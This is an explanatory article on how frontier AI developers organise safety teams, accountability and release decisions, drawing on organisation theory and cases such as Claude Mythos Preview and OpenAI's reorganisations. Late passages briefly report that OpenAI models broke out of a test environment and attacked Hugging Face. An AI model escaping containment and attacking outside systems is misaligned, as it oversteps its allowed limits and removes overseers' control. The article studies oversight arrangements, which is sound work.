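# How AI developers organise safety work: internal engineering and external accountability

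## The division of safety work and the theory used to describe it

AI developers are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Those with the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Most safety work on these models is internal safety engineering, in which the companies' own staff try to make a model behave as intended, test it for dangerous abilities and decide on what terms customers may use it. External accountability exists where governments, independent testers, courts, journalists or the public can require a developer to explain its conduct, question the explanation, judge it and bring about consequences. The division between the two raises both technical and organisational problems, and sociologists had written extensively about the organisational ones long before anyone trained a language model.

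### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's new model in the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, turned out to be very good at breaking into software. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* reports figures from a company test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

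Anthropic's own staff learned of this first. Outsiders heard of the model by accident in late March when, according to the newsletter *The Zero-Day Monster*, a misconfigured content management system exposed internal documents that described it as a step change in performance. On 7 April Anthropic announced its decision not to release the model generally. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* names the companies that received access for defensive work, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that develop or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic had meanwhile been discussing the model with US officials.

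It is harder to say who outside Anthropic could have objected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, evaluated Mythos Preview itself and found that it solved 73% of expert-level security challenges. Yet the institute's access depended on the company. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The US government had more leverage. In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for wider use with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Later that month, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting Mythos back after the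 government gave permission.

People have to test Mythos Preview to find out what it can do, because it is a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings, called weights, a little at a time, until the model's output comes closer to what the data or the feedback rewards. Programmers do not write code for attacking browsers into the model, and nobody can yet reliably detect such an ability by inspecting the finished weights. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, Anthropic stated that it had not explicitly trained the model for these capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

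A developer learns what its model can do largely by testing it, and it is much better placed to run tests than anyone else. It has the weights, the training data, earlier versions for comparison, versions without safeguards, enough computing power for several hundred attempts, and records of how customers use the product. An outsider usually has only the finished product and any further access the developer grants. But the developer's staff may still miss an ability they never tested for, so an outside body could obtain every document the developer holds and not learn of that ability.

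### What counts as accountability

People use the word "accountability" for publishing test results, consulting experts, obeying a regulator and much else. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens thought this looseness made the term nearly useless for analysis. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposed a narrow test with seven elements: (1) there is a relationship between an actor and a forum (a person or body to whom the actor answers), in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

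Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can include fines, damaging publicity or a veto, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to act. Bovens includes this requirement because without it the actor is merely supplying information. For the same reason, he does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. When a developer publishes a system card, its report on a new model's tests and behaviour, it gives potential forums information they can use, but it does not give any particular body the right to an answer.

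The Mythos case meets this standard only in part. Apple and Google received access to a model, not an account of Anthropic's conduct. The UK institute could examine the model and publish an unflattering judgement, so some of the later elements were present. But the obligation was missing if the company could drop the institute from the next round of testing. In the US government's case, the power to grant or refuse permission is control, which Bovens separates from accountability. It is also accountability if the company has to justify itself and answer questions as part of the process.

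Bovens wrote about public bodies, in particular those of the European Union, and his theory fits private firms less well. A minister owes parliament an account by virtue of the office, whereas a company owes one only where a law, a contract or its own promise creates the duty. Bovens does allow informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so his test is least strict in the situation AI developers are most often in. But he also requires that the actor not be free to give whatever account it likes. Whether a voluntary arrangement meets that requirement depends on how easily the developer could stop, or change the terms, once the questions became unwelcome.

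Two further difficulties from his paper also apply to AI developers. The forum faces the "problem of many hands" because so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible. Training makes this worse, since a model's behaviour may result from the combined choices of people who selected data, rated answers and set the release date, rather than from any single decision. A forum can avoid the problem by treating the company as one actor, or by starting with its head, but either approach may miss the person whose judgement failed. The actor faces the "problem of many eyes" because it answers to several forums with different standards. For example, a security agency may want a developer to keep quiet about a finding that independent researchers want published.

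### Rational, natural and open systems

Bovens's test describes a relation between an organisation and someone else, but it does not specify what sort of thing the organisation is. The usual starting point for that question is the work of the sociologist W. Richard Scott, who grouped a century of theories into three perspectives. Each is a way of looking at any organisation, rather than a type of organisation. Scott and Davis (2015) summarise them in the encyclopedia article *Organization*.

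The rational system perspective dominated until the 1930s. It treats an organisation as an instrument designed to reach specific goals, and focuses on those goals and on formal roles. At an AI developer, the obvious example is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. One person sets a threshold, another runs the test, and the result determines what the company does next.

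The natural system perspective treats an organisation primarily as a group of people who have their own interests and friendships and want the organisation to survive, whatever its official purpose. The blog essay *Organizations as open systems* (2019) quotes Scott and Davis's textbook to show that stated goals often differ from those that govern behaviour, and that even sincere goals compete with the effort of keeping the organisation going. Anthropic's origin illustrates this perspective. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, left in December 2020 and emerged months later as a co-founder of Anthropic, alongside other former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder, some of them disagreed with chief executive Sam Altman's attitude to established safety approaches, which an organisation chart would not show.

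The open system perspective emerged in the 1960s and focuses on an organisation's surroundings, such as its investors, rivals, customers, professions and laws. *The Zero-Day Monster* describes the circumstances of the Mythos launch. In the week before the launch, the US vice president and treasury secretary held a call with the heads of five AI companies about language model security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing intelligence about Chinese laboratories that were copying their models' abilities. Someone who studied only Anthropic's internal procedures would miss most of this.

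Scott and Davis point out that the three labels reflect two separate disputes. The first is whether an organisation is a disposable tool or something its members value for its own sake. The second is whether it is largely self-sufficient or thoroughly shaped by its environment. Because the disputes are independent, later theorists could combine positions from each, and James Thompson developed the combination that matters most for safety work.

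### Shielding the technical core

Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) holds that an organisation depends on surroundings it cannot predict, yet its main productive work goes best under predictable conditions. Thompson argues that managers therefore try to seal off the part of the organisation that does this work, the technical core, and place other units around it to deal with the outside world.

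*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists, in order, the methods managers use to protect an organisation's core. They first surround it with input and output units that absorb shocks, as a warehouse does for a factory. Thompson called this buffering. They then smooth the flow of transactions, and they forecast and adapt in advance to changes they can neither absorb nor smooth. If all of this fails, they ration. At an AI developer, the core is the research and training that produce models. Staff who secure computing power and data ahead of need are an input buffer, and sales, policy and communications staff play a similar role on the output side. Lower prices for jobs that can wait smooth demand, preparing for a law before it applies is forecasting, and usage caps are rationing. The stated purpose of restricting the release of Mythos Preview was to protect other people's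 software. The restriction resembles rationing, but differs from it because it did not shield Anthropic's researchers from a surge in orders.

The argument behind Thompson's first proposition is tighter than his prose suggests. *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) reconstructs it in formal logic, with proofs checked by computer. Roughly, organisations judge their technical core by technical rationality, and they try to reduce uncertainty for any part they judge that way. Because influences from the environment cause uncertainty, organisations try to seal the core off from them. The reconstruction also shows that the argument applies only when the core is distinct from the rest of the organisation, which it is not in very small or new firms. In a young laboratory where the same dozen people train the model, court investors and write the safety policy, every outside pressure directly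 affects the technical work.

Thompson's model has a different weakness when applied to learned systems. He knew that technology is itself a source of uncertainty, but his shielding propositions deal with disturbance from outside. Spender and Kessler (1995), in *Managing the Uncertainties of Innovation*, objected that innovation creates uncertainty within the organisation and that the model does not adequately cover it. The Firefox result is an example, because the surprise came from the core and the company then had to protect its surroundings from what the core had produced. Much safety work also protects the surroundings from the core, and a unit that exists to keep disturbance away from researchers is not obviously suited to it.

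More shielding is not always better. In a review of research on buffering, Lynn observes that organisations need exposure to outside influence to stay responsive, but must also limit it to work efficiently. A barrier that protects the people testing a model from a sales deadline may also block an outside researcher's warning.

Internal safety engineering corresponds only approximately to the rational part of Thompson's picture, and external accountability to the open part. This mapping conflates Scott and Davis's two disputes, since people on a company's testing team have careers and loyalties, as in any natural system, while an outside regulator may be as formal and goal-directed as any rational system. It also assumes a clear line between inside and outside, which Scott and Davis's textbook calls "shifting, ambiguous, and arbitrary" for many functions. The line is hard to draw when a government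 institute tests a model before release, or when Microsoft's engineers probe software with a model that the public cannot use. Formal divisions of risk work do not settle where the line falls. The three lines model, for example, separates those who run an activity from those who challenge them and from internal audit, but all three sit within one company. Some arrangements that look internal also exist because outsiders expect to see them.

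### Decoupling, and why developers grow alike

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, developed that last observation into a theory. Organisations adopt offices, policies and programmes partly because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules fit particular tasks badly, and enforcing them closely would disrupt the work and document the misfit. Managers therefore let practice diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection becomes ceremonial, professionals receive wide discretion, and people inside and outside the organisation assume one another's good faith. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud, and they allow that assuming good faith may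 be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

Decoupling should be most common where outsiders find output hard to assess. Customers quickly notice if a model writes bad code, so an AI developer has to control that side of its work tightly, but hardly anyone can tell whether a model is safe enough. Thompson expected organisations to work hardest on the criteria most visible to the outsiders who matter to them, and to look for substitute measures when those outsiders cannot judge the work itself. Both tendencies have the most scope in safety work.

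Meyer and Rowan describe a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more prevalent and more consequential. In this case, an organisation does what its policy requires but does not achieve the intended result. A developer that skips a test its framework requires has decoupled policy from practice, while one that carefully runs every listed test and then releases a model whose dangerous behaviour none of them could detect has decoupled means from ends. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to lead to ever more complicated internal structures, permanent reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals.

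An inspector can catch a skipped test, but it is much harder to fix the other failure, in which organisations comply with the rules without achieving their purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains why attempts to fix it may backfire. A field is opaque when observers struggle to see what organisations do, to connect it with outcomes, and to measure those outcomes. Rule-makers in such a field write uniform, concrete rules with strong incentives to stop organisations from merely pretending to comply. These rules leave little room for the judgement that a complicated problem needs, so closer compliance can lead to poorer results. Wijen's cases are voluntary sustainability standards, which studies have variously found to have positive, negative or no effects. These cases don't prove the point for AI, but learned systems seem to meet all three conditions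 of opacity.

Many developers have a framework despite this uncertainty about its value. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field similar, a process it calls institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, as when a developer needs a government's permission. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a company that does not know how much testing is enough copies a respected rival. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same ideas from one employer to the next, as Clark and others may have done between OpenAI and Anthropic.

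The Decoder's history fits this reasonably well. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it in stages, but the practice did not catch on. The industry converged on securing models before release, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), system cards and scaling policies became standard. These practices may have spread because they work, but isomorphism makes their spread poor evidence that they do. Meyer and Rowan add that organisations with nearly identical formal structures may differ greatly in their daily work, so two developers could publish the same safety framework and run very different tests.

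## Safety teams inside AI developers

Where an AI developer puts its safety staff affects who runs the tests, whom those people answer to, and what happens when they object to a launch. The company's safety framework may not explain any of this. Reporters have closely followed these arrangements at OpenAI, which changed them at least five times between May 2024 and August 2026.

### The kinds of work and where they sit

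Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Capability testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards engineers build the refusals and filters meant to stop customers from misusing a model, and monitoring staff look for misuse and odd behaviour after release. Policy staff write the rules the model should follow and often also deal with governments.

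Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, described the company's safety teams when he testified in May 2026 in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team for the company's safety framework, and an alignment team that helps train models to fit human values. A model policy team develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

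These groups overlap. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems until July 2026, also covered alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* page for autumn 2026 lists an updated Model Spec alongside new protections for teenagers and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, while a post on detecting misaligned models is labelled "Security". The page shows what kinds of work the company does, but not how its teams are organised.

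Other developers organise this work differently. At Google DeepMind, according to a 2024 post by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, one team did both long-term alignment research and dangerous-capability testing, while a sister group handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models. In 2025, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was in its policy division rather than in research. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Any of these arrangements may have changed since, given how often OpenAI's have. Placing testers under the head of policy rather than the head of research affects who hears their results first, because it gives them a shorter route to governments but a longer one to the people training the next model.

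### Separate teams or integrated staff

The main design choice is whether to put safety staff in a separate team or spread them across research and product teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility staff, and that the companies all defended this as better than isolating the work. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in leadership decisions.

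The case for integration is stronger for learned systems than for most products. Anyone who wants to change how a model behaves needs to influence the data and rewards, possibly months before launch. A team that first sees the finished model can ask for a filter, a delay or more training, but all of these are expensive by then. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar argument in July 2026 when the company merged its safety and research organisations. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In a memo to employees, he also said that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles.

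Research on industrial accidents partly supports this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact, so checking each part separately cannot establish it. Investigators at Chernobyl found no single failed component, and the operators insisted they had followed procedure. By the same reasoning, a specialist unit that certifies a model in isolation may miss what happens once engineers connect it to tools, customers and other software. Organisations with good safety records in dangerous work also tend to spread responsibility for safety widely.

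The case for a separate safety team rests on how managers behave under pressure. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that could otherwise go towards a better model, and managers who are judged by the model will find reasons to use them for that instead, even if they aren't cynical. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations that fall behind schedule make up the time by cutting safety margins. They cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost after the US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Giving safety work its own leader and budget at least forces somebody to make that trade-off openly.

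A separate safety team can also bring together knowledge held by different groups. People at NASA and its contractors knew about the fault that destroyed Challenger, but they were spread across many teams. An AI developer that splits biological, cyber and self-improvement risks among three research groups could similarly miss that a model's abilities in one area make its abilities in another more dangerous.

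Separation does not guarantee any of this. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department had its own models and still gave way. Kroll and colleagues recount that the department's stress test found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and that the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change.

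The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "integration" covers several decisions that a company could make separately: where safety staff sit, who manages them, who controls their computing power and who can stop a launch. A safety engineer can work beside the training team every day and still have a manager outside it. The high-reliability organisations in the accident literature share responsibility widely but specify who decides. Chen mostly argues about where staff work and when they get involved. His critics, as The Next Web summarises them, worry about the reporting line, because a team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. A company could satisfy both sides, but it would have to accept people in its research meetings whom the head of research could not overrule.

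### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team had most of what advocates of separate safety teams ask for, including two senior leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and a public promise of resources, which NBC Los Angeles describes as 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier.

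Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in a post signed with Altman that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* later cited a report in Fortune that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. The pledge was spread over four years, which left a lot of room for argument about how much the team should have received after one, and no outside body could enforce the pledge.

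Superalignment offers mixed evidence on whether safety teams should be separate. The team ran short of computing power while it was still separate, despite having its own name, famous leaders and a published commitment. But people could complain about the shortage because the company had promised a specific amount. After the team was integrated, outsiders could not tell how much computing power its work received.

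The next team to close was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced that the team was closing and its members would move elsewhere in the company. He wanted to be less biased, expected to have more impact from outside and felt he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI. Obsolete reports that he also cited constraints on publishing. OpenAI's spokesperson backed his decision to pursue independent research, which explains his departure better than the team's closure. The team probably had little standing of its own, since it closed when its leader left. But a company can close an advisory group without disrupting any test or product, so this closure is weak evidence about how well engineering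 work is integrated.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was largely an internal communications group, although its name suggests alignment research and The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven people, set up in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. According to a TechCrunch passage that Ftrain reproduces, the team's purpose was to communicate that mission to the public and to OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI disbanded the team by February 2026 and moved its staff to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and planned to study how the world would change in response to AI, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The company's alignment research team is a separate group, which Kolter still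 counted among the safety teams three months later. Lists of "disbanded safety teams" that include Mission Alignment therefore mix a communications group with a research programme.

In July 2026, Heidecke left OpenAI, and all of its safety teams came under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

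"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had reported much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over separate areas of risk, and it did not withdraw its story. The two accounts differ mainly over whether several subject leaders who report to the same person count as a team.

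They also differ over motive. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes the change as part of a streamlining before the company's stock market listing, after Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Engadget mentions staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The company's better argument is Chen's memo about faster training and shorter release cycles, which applies to the July merger. The memo does not obviously favour splitting catastrophic risk work by subject, since a company with a coordination problem has some reason to keep the people who coordinate that work in one team.

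By April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson was already telling Obsolete that preparedness work was distributed across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Decisions about governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. Two heads of the preparedness team had also left the role by then. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare project. Yet a year later Kolter still named preparedness as one of the company's safety groups. Outsiders could therefore defend recording the team either as dissolved in 2025 or as still active in 2026.

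It is much harder to establish whether any of this made OpenAI's models less safe. No one has published a comparison of how quickly staff found problems, or how often they delayed a launch, before and after a reorganisation. The company was also reorganising nearly everything else. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the exits of the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month, and one of its sources called the changes an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Bromley and Powell would expect continual reform at an organisation that cannot connect its safety work to results. OpenAI's record fits that expectation, but it would also fit a company that was growing very fast and preparing to sell shares.

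The clearer harm from reorganising safety teams is the loss of staff and institutional memory. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk case that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reports. One former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Every reorganisation makes this harder to establish, both for employees and for any outside body that later wants to know who was responsible. Later conflicts at the company, including those covered in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* and the dismissals in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, were about more than how teams were organised.

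### Counting safety staff

The best-known estimate of how many people work on safety at AI developers comes from Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which presents it as rough. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety.

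The 373 are spread unevenly across companies. OpenAI accounts for roughly 200 and xAI for two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Meta is not in the count. Mentat raises the serious objection that the estimate isn't based on a definition of safety work. Kolter also put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, but the groups he listed included people who write model behaviour rules or investigate misuse. A company that counted only alignment researchers would report a far smaller number for the same workforce.

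A narrower definition of safety work gives a much smaller count. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left by August. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people individually giving up. His 16 and Kolter's 200 can't be compared to measure growth in OpenAI's safety staff, because the two men were counting different jobs. Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate, but they cover roughly the same category at both dates, so they are better evidence of a decline in that group than Olson's are of any change over time.

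Full-time counts also miss a product engineer who spends two days a week on misuse filters, or a security specialist who protects the model's weights. Integration makes headcounts even less reliable. If a company dissolves a team of 30 and each member keeps doing safety work for half the week, the amount of work halves, but a count of full-time staff falls to zero and a count of everyone who does any safety work stays at 30. Headcount also leaves out computing power, the resource Leike complained about.

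### Influence without authority

A larger safety staff would not help much if product teams could ignore it. Researchers have interviewed people in this position, though mostly in the older field of responsible AI, which deals with issues such as bias and fairness. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2020) drew on semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, who described unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that discouraged the work. Decision-makers tended to wait for outside pressure before acting.

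Four years later, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 professionals working on AI ethics for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). By then many companies had created dedicated roles, but the people in them still had little formal power and did not own the products they were trying to change. They worked opportunistically, building reusable tools and processes and telling product teams that regulation was coming or that an ethical problem was really a quality problem. These tactics had limited success. The title refers to the ethics work that gets done when only arguments about regulation or quality succeed, which leaves out concerns that are neither legal risks nor product defects.

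Both studies rely on small groups of people describing their own jobs, and product managers might give a different account. Neither study covered frontier safety teams. A tester whose results feed into a published safety framework has a more established role in the launch process than an ethics adviser had in 2020, but the problem of authority looks similar. The warning signs Kroll and colleagues see in AI companies include safety reviews without veto power and goals that reward releases and growth.

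Appointing an official sceptic does not solve this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold were sincere, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from deciding the matter. According to the paper, the important thing is for the organisation to agree beforehand to treat a certain concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

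Google's site reliability engineering includes such an agreement. Google developed the method in the 2000s to settle an ongoing dispute between developers, who wanted to release new features, and operations staff, who wanted nothing to break. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer et al., 2016) explains how it works. The two sides first agree on a target, for instance that 99.9% of requests to a service must succeed over a quarter. The remaining 0.1% is the "error budget". If the service receives a billion requests that quarter, a million may fail. Developers can release as fast as they like while some of the budget is left. Once it is used up, they stop all releases except urgent repairs until the service is reliable enough again.

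The reliability engineers therefore do not need to persuade anyone that a particular release is risky. They can work closely with developers, as advocates of integration want, while the rule gives them the standing that advocates of separation want. They can also put pressure on developers by handing back a persistently unreliable service, so that the developers have to answer its alarms at night. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on senior managers who will enforce a halt when a product team objects.

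Safety teams could borrow the method for some of their work. A developer could limit how often its filters let through a known kind of harmful request, measure the rate every week, and freeze new features when it exceeded the limit. This would resemble an ordinary reliability target, because failures are frequent and quick to measure, and both sides can see the consequences. The method fits dangerous-capability testing much less well, because nobody can set a quarterly allowance for helping people make biological weapons, and a model may have the ability for months before anyone finds out. A company can still agree in advance to stop a launch if a test gives a certain result, but the people who run the test have to defend their threshold without frequent small failures as evidence that they set it in the right place.

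## From safety tests to release decisions

In a safety framework, a developer tries to decide in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first such framework that September, and by 2025 twelve developers had one.

### The steps and the people behind them

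A framework is written as a sequence of if-then rules, and someone has to make a judgement at every step. The table sets out the steps at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Step | Who supplies the input | Who can stop or change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a hazard | Staff who draft the framework | Whoever approves the framework (at Anthropic, the board) |
| Set a threshold | Subject specialists, sometimes after surveying outside experts | Whoever approves the framework |
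| Test the model | Testing teams and some outside laboratories | Safety, security and research staff, who can pause a run |
| Choose safeguards | Safeguards, security and alignment engineers | Company leaders, who can hold work back until protections are ready |
| Write up the case | Specialists on each hazard | Colleagues can object, but only leaders can reject it |
| Obtain advice | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; at Anthropic, internal reviewers and usually some outsiders | Nobody, because the advice does not bind |
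| Decide | OpenAI's leadership; at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The people deciding and, in some cases, the board |
| Review | Later tests, incidents and staff complaints | Company leaders and the board |

Whoever writes the list of hazards has a lot of influence, because a danger left off the list cannot hold up a release under the framework. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its April 2025 revision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

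Some thresholds are fairly exact. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and the increase is plausibly due in large part to automation. For example, if computing power triples and training methods become three times more efficient in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Other thresholds are less exact. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and experts could disagree about whether a given model does.

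When a model crosses a threshold, the company can still release it but says it will meet a higher standard of protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

### Who recommends, who decides and who may overrule

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders. The group examines what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

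In November 2026, OpenAI described this step more loosely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, but the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Read literally, this makes the group's review optional, even though it is the only formal step between the people who test a model and the executives who want to sell it. The wording may only mean that routine decisions skip the group.

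At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the model. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. It is sensible to apply the strictest check here, because a company racing its competitors will be tempted by this argument.

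The Responsible Scaling Officer has an awkward combination of jobs: approving releases, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports that colleagues have broken it. Anthropic offsets this by letting staff report to another executive instead, and by showing the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. It also pays for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether those procedures made anything safer, so it would miss the means-ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe. Risk reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so a report can come after the decision it reviews. However, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

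Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company monitors for these levels throughout a model's life and plans how to respond when a model reaches one. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, which the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The review considers the new version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", so the company decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

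### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is unusually well documented. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) on its latest models for two weeks. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI paused the training because of the accident, not because a model had crossed a threshold.

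OpenAI applied the framework on the night of 6 August because early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it started applying stricter controls before it knew.

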